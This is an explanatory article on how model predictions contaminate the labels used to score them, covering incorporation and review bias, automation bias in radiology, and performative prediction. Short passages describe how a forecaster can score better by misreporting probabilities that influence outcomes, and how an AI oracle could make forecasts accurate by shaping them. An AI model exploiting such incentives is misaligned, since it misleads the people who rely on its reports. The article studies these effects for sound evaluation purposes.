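# Labels produced by people who have already seen a model's prediction

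## How a prediction can enter the label it is scored against

A predictive model estimates an answer that is not yet on record, such as whether a patient has a disease, which category a document belongs to, or whether an event will happen by a certain date. A *label* is the recorded answer used to train a model or score its predictions. A *labeler* is anyone who produces a label, such as an annotator, a clinician, or the official who declares how a forecasting question came out. People who grade a model against labels assume, usually without saying so, that each label would have been the same whatever the model had predicted. That assumption can fail if the labeler has already seen the prediction.

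A model marks a small area of the left breast on a mammogram as cancer. A radiologist sees the mark, looks closely at the area and signs a report calling it suspicious. Some months later, the hospital evaluates the model by comparing its output with the signed reports. The model's output and the report agree, so the case is counted as a correct prediction. The radiologist might have written the same report without the mark. If not, the prediction was counted as correct only because it changed the label.

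Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, studied a commercial detector of bleeding inside the skull that had processed 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals. Radiologists had the detector's results available while they dictated their reports. Language models then read the reports to determine which scans showed a bleed, and the study graded the detector against those readings. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that this introduces an element of "incorporation bias", the term in diagnostic research for a test's result influencing the reference answers used to judge it. Some of the radiologists may have written their reports without looking at the detector's results.

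*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) describes free-text radiology reports as a frequent reference in evaluations of imaging AI. The interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found that comparing AI results with reports was fairly common, partly because it is simple. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a monitoring service that tells hospitals how often their AI tools and their radiologists' reports agree. The meaning of this agreement rate depends heavily on whether the radiologists saw the AI result before writing their reports.

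### Confirmed labels and blind labels

A *confirmed label* comes from someone who saw the model's prediction before labeling, whether or not they agreed with it. A radiologist who sees the model's mark and overrules it has still produced a confirmed label. A *blind label* comes from someone who did not see the prediction or anything derived from it.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, collected confirmed labels in nearly their simplest form. Readers at two British hospital trusts looked at chest X-rays alongside a commercial AI tool's findings and chose either "Accept" or "Reject", in ten sessions over three months. Neither vendor updated its software in that time, yet readers at one trust accepted more of the output in later sessions. Luis and colleagues suspect growing automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated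 advice. Readers getting used to the tool might produce the same trend, and with four readers per site it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

A radiologist can learn about a prediction from something derived from it, such as a tag in a worklist. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study in which software computed predictions for all 461,818 women but displayed them only to radiologists who chose an AI-supported viewer. Radiologists who used ordinary software were supposed to be blind to the predictions, but the worklist already showed a "normal" tag on examinations predicted to be normal. Some radiologists read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to ordinary software for the rest. They could therefore know that the remaining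 examinations had no "normal" tag, so those readings were not fully blind. The leak was partial, since 53.3% of examinations in the group without AI support still had a "normal" prediction, against 59.4% in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues treat the habit as a selection bias and correct for it statistically.

### Would the label have been the same with the prediction hidden?

A label can be used to score a prediction only if the labeler would have given the same label without seeing the prediction. Otherwise, the prediction has influenced the label it is scored against.

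Nobody can observe the same case under two different predictions, so it helps to describe the prediction's effect with probabilities. For a given case, let p be the prediction shown, a number between 0 and 1, and let q(p) be the probability that the label is positive when p is shown. Suppose a radiologist would report cancer with probability 0.3 after seeing a prediction of 0.1 beside a mammogram, and with probability 0.6 after seeing 0.9 beside the same mammogram. Then q(0.1) = 0.3 and q(0.9) = 0.6. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a similar function for predictions that alter the true probability of an event. The function q is slightly broader because it also covers labels that change while the underlying fact stays the same.

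The function q describes what happens to the label when the number on the screen changes and the scan does not. Even if q is flat, a good model's predictions go together with the labels across many scans, because both the numbers and the share of positive labels are higher where there is cancer. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as a causal intervention, with an outcome that depends on both a person's features and the prediction made from them. An ordinary log of past predictions and labels mixes these two influences, so q is hard to recover from it.

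*Offline scoring* means scoring a prediction against answers it could not have affected, so q does not depend on p. *Online scoring* means scoring it against answers recorded after people saw the prediction and acted on it, so q may depend on p.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, gave an early formal statement of the offline condition. They proposed a question-answering system that earns a score only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads its answer. Let F be the quantity in question and o the system's output. On the hidden occasions,

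E[F | hidden, o] = E[F | hidden],

where E is the expected value. The expected truth is the same whatever the system outputs.

Their toy experiment shows a drawback of this arrangement. A small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6, with a public forecast of 6, therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not. A network trained on public forecasts could have reached zero error by predicting 10.5 for this company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would then be accurate partly because it had influenced the profit.

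*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent version of the idea for training. It requires that training depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior, with no feedback from the effects of the model's own deployed predictions. Effects observed later may be included in a larger dataset for a subsequent training run. A label is therefore offline only relative to a particular prediction. The model now in training cannot affect the labels in a fixed dataset, but an earlier model's predictions may well have shaped them.

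### Three routes from prediction to label

A prediction can influence the label it is scored against by changing how the labeler interprets the evidence, what evidence the labeler has, or what happens to the patient.

In the **judgment route**, the prediction changes how the labeler interprets the evidence, but not the evidence itself. For example, a radiologist might call an ambiguous shadow on a mammogram a mass if the model has marked it, but normal tissue otherwise. Anchoring and automation bias act through this route.

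In the **evidence route**, the prediction changes which tests, searches or records exist. Because of the mark, the woman comes back for an ultrasound and a biopsy, and a pathologist finds cancer cells. Without the mark, she goes home, no tissue is examined, and she is recorded as normal even though she has the same cancer. In PRAIM, the software included a "safety net", an alert that appeared only after a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077. This led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 diagnoses of breast cancer, which Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed. Some of those cancers would presumably have been found later, through symptoms or at the next screening, but in that round 204 labels became positive, with tissue evidence, because of a prediction.

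In the **event route**, the prediction changes what happens, so even a perfectly accurate label differs from the one that would have been recorded without it. Suppose the label records whether the woman develops invasive cancer within three years. The mark leads a surgeon to remove a growth that had not yet become invasive, no invasive cancer follows, and the prediction is counted as a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same pattern with a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure does not fall, and the model appears to overestimate risk.

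A prediction that changes the event itself can also make the model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concerns models that stay accurate after deployment while doing harm, as could happen if doctors withheld a treatment from patients who were predicted to do badly. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) provides a small experimental example. Participants faced the same choice in five consecutive rounds, and after each round they learned what an AI had predicted, what they had chosen and what they had won. The AI's prediction policy never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants adapted their behavior to the predictions.

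How much a prediction can change the event or the labeler's judgment depends on the kind of label. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts outcomes that are already in the data with answers that experts must supply. Its example of recorded outcomes is the deaths and complications that hospitals had recorded for the 1,414,006 patients used to build a surgical risk calculator. A prediction can hardly affect the judgment that a patient has died, but a surgeon who acts on a risk estimate may prevent a death. The paper's example of expert labels is the majority verdict of at least seven ophthalmologists, which developers used to check a model that reads retinal photographs. Nothing that happens after a photograph is taken can change what it shows, but the ophthalmologists' judgments could be influenced if they saw the model's output.

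The three routes call for different remedies. The most familiar remedy, hiding the prediction from the labeler, closes only the judgment route. A pathologist who doesn't know that a model was involved reads the biopsy blind, but the biopsy was done because of the model's alert. Blinding the clerk who records, three years later, that no invasive cancer appeared doesn't close the event route either. To close all three routes, the prediction must also be hidden from everyone whose decisions affect testing or treatment. Engineers can do this by *silent running*, which means computing and storing predictions in live use without showing them to anyone.

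### Label quality and label independence

Label quality is how close a label comes to the truth, and label independence is whether q is flat. A label can have either one without the other, though people often treat both as "good ground truth".

Labels can be poor even when no model's prediction has influenced them. For example, *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Puche-Sarmiento, 2026) examined the labels for an enlarged heart in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. The labels came from the text of radiology reports, and they identified only 1% of the cases that radiologists confirmed by looking at the images.

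Incomplete labels can distort a score even when they are fully independent of the model. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography model on images of 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016, whose radiologists had never seen its output. The model caught 91.3% of the cancers found at that screening, but only 54.1% when cancers found over the following 39 months were also counted. The difference comes from cancers the radiologists had not found at the screening, some of which may not have been visible yet.

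In the PRAIM breast cancer screening study, radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6%. Finding more cancers probably made the labels more accurate, though Eisemann and colleagues caution that some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. But the labels are poorly suited to scoring the model, because its correct alerts helped bring about the biopsies that confirmed them. If both the model and the radiologists missed a cancer, the woman stayed recorded as healthy, at least until the cancer was found some other way.

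In the extreme case, a labeler copies every one of a model's answers. If the model is right 95% of the time, the labels are also 95% accurate, which may be better than the labeler could have managed alone. The model scores 100% against these labels, and would still score 100% if it were right half the time.

Improving the quality of labels can leave them just as dependent on the model's prediction. Flanders and colleagues compared four ways of extracting answers from their radiology reports, using different combinations of language models. The detector's score ranged from 0.522 to 0.571, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All four sets of answers came from the same reports, written by radiologists who had access to the detector's results.

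### The accuracy measures

Six measures recur in this field. For the first four in the table, suppose 1,000 women have a scan and 100 of them have cancer according to the label. The model flags 150 women, 80 with cancer and 70 without.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of positive cases that the model flags | 80 of 100 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | Share of negative cases that the model leaves unflagged | 830 of 900 = 0.92 |
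| Positive predictive value (PPV, precision) | Share of flagged cases that are positive | 80 of 150 = 0.53 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV | 2 × 80 / (100 + 150) = 0.64 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random positive case gets a higher prediction than a random negative one | Positives at 0.9 and 0.4, negatives at 0.6 and 0.1: 3 of 4 pairs in the right order = 0.75 |
| Brier score | Average squared gap between prediction and label, coded 1 or 0; lower is better | A prediction of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the label is positive and 0.64 if it is negative |

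AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell the groups apart and 1 for one that separates them perfectly. PPV depends strongly on how common the condition is. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, specificity was 0.943, but only 1.7% of the women had cancer, so the published rates imply that only about one in seven of the women the model flagged had it. F1 does not count the cases that a model correctly classifies as negative. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures against two criteria and found that F1 was the only one that met neither.

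One criterion is that a measure be *proper*, meaning that a forecaster cannot expect to score better by reporting anything other than the correct probabilities. The Brier score is proper. If the chance of a positive label is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a penalty of 0.21, and one who says 1.0 can expect 0.30.

A proper scoring rule guarantees that honest predictions get the best expected score only if showing a prediction doesn't change the chance of a positive label. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that once predictions can influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. Suppose that showing 0.7 leaves the chance of a positive label at 0.7, while showing 1.0 raises it to 0.95. Under squared error, the expected penalty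 is 0.21 for saying 0.7 and only 0.05 for saying 1.0, even though 0.7 matches the resulting chance exactly and 1.0 overstates it.

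## Incorporation bias and review bias in diagnostic research

Medical researchers wrote about labels that depend on the prediction decades before hospitals bought predictive software. In a study of diagnostic accuracy, the prediction is the result of an *index test*, the test whose accuracy is being measured, such as a blood test, a scan or a physical examination. The label comes from a *reference standard*, the procedure used to determine whether the patient has the condition. For example, a model that analyzes mammograms is an index test, and a biopsy is a common reference standard.

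Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 that a test may look better than it is unless researchers interpret it and establish the true diagnosis without letting either influence the other. They also warned against studying too narrow a range of sick and healthy patients. They thought attention to both problems might have prevented the early optimism and later disappointment over two tests: carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein that doctors hoped would reveal bowel cancer, and nitro-blue tetrazolium, a dye test on white blood cells for bacterial infection.

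### Definitions

*Incorporation bias* arises when the index test is, by rule, part of the reference standard. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give the example of a study that reported how well troponin T, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, predicted major cardiac events. One of those events was a heart attack, and the study defined a heart attack by a raised troponin T. (In fairness, its main purpose was to evaluate a different blood marker.)

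*Diagnostic review bias* arises when the person who reads the reference standard knows the result of the index test. Here the reference standard is separate evidence, such as a second scan, but a reader who knows that the index test was positive may search it harder for signs of disease, as Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) note in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*.

*Test review bias* is the reverse case, in which the person who reads the index test knows the reference result. This bias can hardly arise with finished software because it processes only its input, but that input might include the reference result, such as a biopsy result in a patient's record.

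*Partial verification bias* arises when the index test's result influences who gets the reference test, and the study leaves out everyone who doesn't get it. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. Surgeons seldom operate on a child without pain in the lower right abdomen, so most children who had neither the pain nor appendicitis never entered the study. Among the children who did, 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without it had the pain, which put the symptom's specificity at 5% and made the symptom look worthless.

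*Differential verification bias* arises when the index result influences which reference test a patient gets, and the two reference tests can disagree. Appelboam and colleagues examined whether patients with a broken elbow can still straighten the arm. All 647 adults who could not straighten it had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, only 58 had an X-ray, which showed two fractures. Doctors followed up the other 253 and found problems in three, so the test had missed five known injuries. Kohn and colleagues estimate that X-rays of everyone would have shown about six more, more than doubling the misses.

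Diagnostic review bias works through the judgment route, and the two verification biases through the evidence route. In incorporation bias, the prediction is a term in the formula for the label, so q(p) depends on p by definition, even if no one's judgment is affected.

Kohn and colleagues count review bias as a kind of incorporation bias. Flanders and colleagues used the term just as broadly for their bleeding detector, whose results radiologists could see while dictating. Under the narrower definitions of Pavlou and colleagues, this is diagnostic review bias, because no rule made the detector's output part of the report. The narrower definitions seem more useful because the remedies differ: researchers address incorporation bias by removing the index test from the labeling rule, and review bias by hiding the test's result from the reader.

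### A worked two-by-two table

Suppose that 100 sick and 100 healthy patients take a test, and that readers who don't know the results label every patient correctly. The test is positive for 70 of the sick patients and negative for 80 of the healthy ones. That leaves 50 discordant cases, in which the test and label disagree: 30 sick patients who test negative and 20 healthy patients who test positive.

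Now a different group of readers labels the same patients knowing the test results. They adopt the test's answer in half of the discordant cases, so they label fifteen sick patients "healthy" and ten healthy patients "sick".

| | Blind label: sick | Blind label: healthy | Confirmed label: sick | Confirmed label: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 70 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| Test negative | 30 | 80 | 15 | 95 |
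| Total | 100 | 100 | 95 | 105 |

Sensitivity rises from 70/100 = 70% to 80/95 = 84.2%, and specificity from 80/100 = 80% to 95/105 = 90.5%, although the test has not changed and 25 of the 200 labels are now wrong. The number of patients labeled "sick" falls only from 100 to 95, so checking the disease's prevalence would not reveal the problem.

Researchers often combine sensitivity and specificity in the *diagnostic odds ratio* (DOR), the odds of a positive test among the sick divided by the odds of a positive test among the healthy. A useless test has a DOR of 1. In terms of the table,

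DOR = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives).

The DOR is (70 × 80) / (20 × 30) = 9.3 with blind labels and (80 × 95) / (10 × 15) = 50.7 with confirmed labels. It rises so much because each switched case moves from an error count in the denominator to a correct count in the numerator. Halving both error counts multiplies the DOR by four, and the larger correct counts multiply it by about another 1.4.

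The example assumes that the blind readers made no mistakes. If they had made some, a few of the switches would have been corrections, and the same table could describe an improvement in the labels.

High agreement does not prove influence either. Strebel and colleagues, whose data Kohn and colleagues rework, tested 212 people with severe coughs for whooping cough and concluded that 27 had it. Bacterial culture detected eight of the 27, and a genetic test detected ten, including five of those eight. Measured against culture, the genetic test's sensitivity was 5/8 = 62.5%, but its true sensitivity was 10/27 = 37%. The figure measured against culture was higher because the two tests tended to miss the same patients, which can happen without anyone seeing the other test's result.

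### Cases that test the definitions

Meadway and colleagues compared Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins after an injection of dye. According to Pavlou and colleagues, Ransohoff and Feinstein cited the study as an example of diagnostic review bias because nothing indicated that anyone had examined the venograms independently of the Doppler results. The study fits the definition well, since the ultrasound result does not change how a venogram looks and someone else could have read it blind. The order of the tests affects only which bias is possible, because whoever performs or reads the second test may know the result of the first. It is unknown whether knowing the Doppler results changed any diagnosis in this study.

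A decision to operate is harder to classify as a label, because it has some features of both incorporation bias and review bias. Mater and colleagues evaluated X-rays and CT scans for detecting a malfunctioning shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. Their reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to replace or repair the shunt, which the surgeons made after looking at the images. Pavlou and colleagues call this incorporation bias, even though the surgeons had no rule for how much weight to give the images. Unlike the venogram's reader, the surgeon has no separate scan to interpret, and a blinded surgeon would have to decide on brain surgery without imaging. Findings from the operation would be more independent evidence, but they exist only for patients who had surgery, so relying on them introduces partial verification bias. Pavlou and colleagues consider the choice reasonable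 because there was no independent standard. The same difficulty arises when developers score a model against the tests or treatments that clinicians order after seeing its alerts.

Labels from people who have seen the test result can still support some conclusions. Kohn and colleagues discuss a study of shunt X-rays that used the neurosurgeon's final diagnosis as its reference standard. The bias would have raised the X-ray's measured sensitivity, but the sensitivity was still inadequate, so they conclude that a normal X-ray cannot rule out a malfunction. A high sensitivity would have been weak evidence for the test, because the bias could have inflated it.

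A recent veterinary radiology study is a purer case of incorporation. Ndiaye and colleagues compared a commercial AI system with 11 radiologists on X-rays of 40 dogs and 10 cats. They classified each finding as normal or abnormal by the median opinion of the radiologists who had read the case (fewer than six on average), together with the AI's own output. In a commentary on the study, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) call this circular logic.

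Suppose six radiologists and the AI vote on a finding, and the majority sets the reference label. The AI's vote determines the label only when the radiologists split three to three, and the AI is then automatically scored as correct. Each radiologist's vote also counted toward the label used to grade that radiologist, so the comparison between the AI and the radiologists is probably less distorted than the AI's accuracy taken alone.

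Blinding the radiologists to the AI's output would not make the combined label independent of it, because the AI's vote is part of the consensus. Recomputing the consensus without that vote would remove the incorporation, though Joslyn and colleagues point out that a consensus of radiologists is an imperfect standard anyway. They also object that Ndiaye and colleagues used disagreement among all the readers, including the AI, to decide which cases were ambiguous. The AI therefore influenced both the labels and the classification of cases as easy or hard. Even so, its overall sensitivity was only 0.688.

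A study can also be free from incorporation bias but at risk of diagnostic review bias. Mackie, Koduri and colleagues (2015), in *Accuracy of musculoskeletal imaging for the diagnosis of polymyalgia rheumatica*, rated the two biases separately in studies of scans for this inflammatory disease of the shoulders and hips. In one study, the doctors made their diagnosis before the ultrasound and had instructions not to use the scan. Mackie and colleagues rated the study free from incorporation bias but recorded a concern about diagnostic review bias, because the person who performed the scan was sometimes the person who assessed the patient.

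The same labels can also be independent of one test but not of another. Maisel and colleagues studied a blood test for heart failure, B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP). Two cardiologists agreed on each patient's diagnosis without knowing the BNP result but after seeing the chest X-ray, so the diagnoses were blind labels for BNP and confirmed labels for the X-ray. The paper also reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues discount this finding because it reflects how much weight the cardiologists gave to heart size.

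### How large the effects are in published studies

Several research groups have tried to measure these biases by comparing published studies. They collect meta-analyses, each of which pools many studies of the same test, and check whether studies with a particular design flaw report higher accuracy than those without it. They usually express the result as a *relative diagnostic odds ratio* (RDOR), the DOR in studies with the flaw divided by the DOR in studies without it. An RDOR of 1 means no difference. In the worked example, the RDOR is 50.7 / 9.3 = 5.4.

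Lijmer, Mol and colleagues examined 184 studies of 218 tests in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (1999). Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 487 studies from 31 other meta-analyses in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006), using a regression that estimated the effects of 13 design features together. They also let each effect vary between meta-analyses, which widened their confidence intervals.

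| Design flaw | RDOR (95% interval), Lijmer and colleagues | RDOR (95% interval), Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard read with knowledge of the index result | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | Not estimated separately |
| Single-blind or unblinded reading | Not comparable | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |
| Incorporation | Not comparable | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
| Differential verification | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
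| Partial verification | No consistent effect | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) |

The estimates for unblinded reading and incorporation point toward inflated accuracy, but the data are also compatible with no effect. Partial verification tends to raise sensitivity and lower specificity, and Rutjes and colleagues point out that these two changes can cancel in an odds ratio. Such cancellation can't explain the lack of a clear effect for review bias, which normally raises both sensitivity and specificity.

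Later work has clarified little. Morris, Selman and colleagues (2011), in *Methodological quality of test accuracy studies included in systematic reviews*, analyzed 300 studies in obstetrics and gynecology and found that no single quality item, including blinded reading, had a significant effect on accuracy. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) listed partial and differential verification bias among the sources with consistent evidence. It did not list incorporation bias or review bias, and it described the evidence for unlisted sources as limited.

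These estimates are lower than the worked table's partly because the table assumes that readers switch half of the discordant cases. If they switch one in ten, the confirmed labels give 72 true positives, 27 false negatives, 18 false positives and 83 true negatives. Sensitivity is 72.7%, specificity is 82.2%, and the RDOR is 1.3, the same as the estimate by Lijmer and colleagues. The upper end of their interval, 1.9, corresponds to switching only a little over a fifth. For the tests that doctors were using in those decades, the average effect of an informed reader was probably closer to these lower figures than to the table's.

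This average may still be a poor guide to any particular test. The index tests that Rutjes and colleagues covered ranged from questions about symptoms to laboratory measurements and imaging, and the reference standards presumably varied as much. Knowing the index result can sway someone judging a faint shadow, but it will hardly change whether bacteria grow in a dish. Studies with an objective reference standard therefore pull the average toward 1, whether or not their readers were blind. Some evidence against this explanation is that Rutjes and colleagues estimated that the effect of blinding barely varied between meta-analyses. That estimate may not be very reliable, though, because they had only 84 double-blind studies to compare against.

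The categories are also coarse. "Single-blind or unblinded" mixes studies in which the reader of the reference standard knew the index result with studies in which only the reader of the index test was unblinded. Another 216 of the 487 studies did not report whether readers were blind, and these had an RDOR of 0.9 (0.6–1.3). Only 24 studies, from eight meta-analyses, were classed as having incorporation. Some of those may not have involved it, because when only a few studies failed to report a feature, Rutjes and colleagues put them in the flawed group.

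Perhaps the most serious limitation is that these comparisons are between studies. A team that blinds its readers may also recruit different patients or use better equipment, and a regression can adjust only for what the papers report. Giving readers the same cases with and without the index result avoids this problem and directly measures how often they change their interpretation.

### How reviewers check for these biases

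Researchers who write systematic reviews usually rate each accuracy study with a tool called QUADAS, short for Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies. The original version, which the University of Bristol still publishes, has 14 questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "unclear". Five of them concern the biases defined above. In paraphrase, they are:

| Question | Bias |
|---|---|
| 5. Did all patients, or a random selection of them, get a reference test? | Partial verification |
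| 6. Did patients get the same reference test whatever the index result? | Differential verification |
| 7. Was the reference standard independent of the index test? | Incorporation |
| 10. Did readers interpret the index test without knowing the reference result? | Test review |
| 11. Did readers interpret the reference standard without knowing the index result? | Diagnostic review |

The two questions can have different answers for the same study. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) applied the tool to research on how well police officers recognize drug-impaired drivers. For a laboratory study by Bigelow and colleagues, Kane answered "yes" to question 11 because the reading was blind, but "no" to question 7 because he judged that the reference standard was not independent.

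QUADAS-2 grouped its questions into four domains: patient selection, index test, reference standard, and flow and timing. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues introduced the current version, QUADAS-3, in February 2026. Its domains are participants, index test, target condition, and analysis. The target condition domain replaces the reference standard domain, so concerns about a labeler who knew the index test result fit best there. The analysis domain replaces flow and timing, which covered verification bias.

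Two of the other changes are relevant to confirmed labels. Reviewers now rate each accuracy estimate separately, whereas under QUADAS-2 they rated the study as a whole. In the heart failure study, they could rate the BNP estimate as sound on this point and the chest X-ray estimate as biased. Reviewers must also begin by describing an ideal accuracy trial for their question and then judge the actual studies with that trial in mind. In the ideal trial of a detector of bleeding in the skull, radiologists who had never seen the detector's output would presumably decide which patients had a bleed.

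All versions of the tool depend on what authors disclose. Fewer than half of the studies that Morris and colleagues examined reported that the reference test's readers were blind to the index result. Reporting checklists, including those for AI studies, are meant to make such omissions less common, but a reviewer who finds nothing about blinding in a paper can still only answer "unclear".

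## How far a shown prediction moves the labeler

The most direct measure of how much a prediction influences a labeler is the *adoption rate*. This is the share of cases in which the labeler adopts the model's answer after seeing it, out of those in which the labeler would otherwise have disagreed with the model. In the worked table of 200 patients, the adoption rate was first 50% and then 10%. Experimenters seldom report it, because they would need to know what each labeler would have answered alone.

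### Anchoring and automation bias

*Anchoring* is the tendency of a judgment to move toward a value the person has already seen, even if that value carries no information. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People estimated 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026).

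*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, where a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. A radiologist who looks only where the software has left a mark shows automation bias, while one who studies the whole scan but settles on a probability close to the displayed one has anchored. The two effects are hard to separate in practice, and the measurements in most of the experiments below would include either.

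Low effort is a different problem. An annotator who clicks "accept" on every screen to finish sooner may have no opinion of the model, and would probably label carelessly without it. But showing the model's predictions makes all the careless errors match them, when the errors would otherwise vary.

### How far a labeler should move

Changing a label after seeing a prediction is often the right thing to do. Suppose an annotator puts the odds that a case is positive at 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. A model then predicts "negative". The model is right 90% of the time on both positive and negative cases, and its mistakes are independent of the annotator's. It predicts "negative" for 90% of negative cases and 10% of positive ones, so by Bayes' rule

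odds after = odds before × (0.1 / 0.9) = 4 × 1/9 = 4/9.

The odds of a positive case are now 4 to 9, so its probability has dropped from 80% to 31% and the annotator should switch. If the model were right only 75% of the time, the odds would be 4 to 3, and the annotator should keep the original answer with less confidence. When the annotator's and model's mistakes are independent, the annotator should switch if the model's accuracy exceeds their own confidence.

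Moving further than this benchmark is bias, and moving less is the opposite error. The calculation assumes that the labeler knows how accurate the model is on cases of this kind. A labeler who overestimates the model's accuracy can reason correctly and still follow it too often.

Even when an annotator updates perfectly on a model's prediction, the resulting label is no longer independent of the model. Take 100 cases in which the annotator always starts at 80% confidence and is right 80 times. The model is right 90 times, and the two can expect to disagree on 26 cases, with the model right in 18 of them. If the annotator switches to the model's answer whenever they disagree, the labels improve from 80% to 90% accuracy, but they now match the model in all 100 cases, including the ten it got wrong, instead of the 74 expected if the annotator had labeled blind.

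### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of a purported AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the radiologists then chose their own. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

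| Readers | Mean experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment did not measure how readers performed without AI suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Accounts of the experiment, including the review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, tend to say that inexperienced readers' accuracy "fell" from 79.7% to 19.8%, but 79.7% is their accuracy with correct suggestions, not their unaided accuracy. If they would have got 50% right alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and wrong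 ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have got 75% right alone, correct suggestions raised it by only about 5 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 55.

The harm done by wrong suggestions is therefore unknown, but the experiment is still good evidence that the labels depended on the suggestions. Comparing two different predictions is enough to show dependence, without a third condition in which readers see none. The main weakness of this evidence is that each reader's two scores come from different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder. However, difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points.

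It is also unclear how much of the movement was bias. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median of two. It was reasonable for people with those beliefs to follow the system. They were too confident in it, since it was right in only 70% of the 40 test cases, but the ten correct suggestions at the start had encouraged them to trust it. Sánchez adds that the system's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. He concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible but does not provide an estimate for routine screening.

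### Experiments that included unaided reading

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. They read each scan once with commercial software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked a harmless structure, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm. The radiologists rated each segment of artery on a four-point scale from "certainly not present" to "certainly present".

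The three least experienced readers gave the falsely marked structures 30 ratings in total. Without the software, 19 of the 30 were "certainly not present". With it, only seven were, so at least 12 of the 19 confident and correct ratings changed. These readers probably accepted the software's mark in fewer than 12 of the 19 cases, because some ratings may have changed only to "likely not present". The number of "certainly not present" ratings fell from 18 to 14 among the three moderately experienced readers, a change that could easily be chance, and stayed at 19 among the three most experienced readers.

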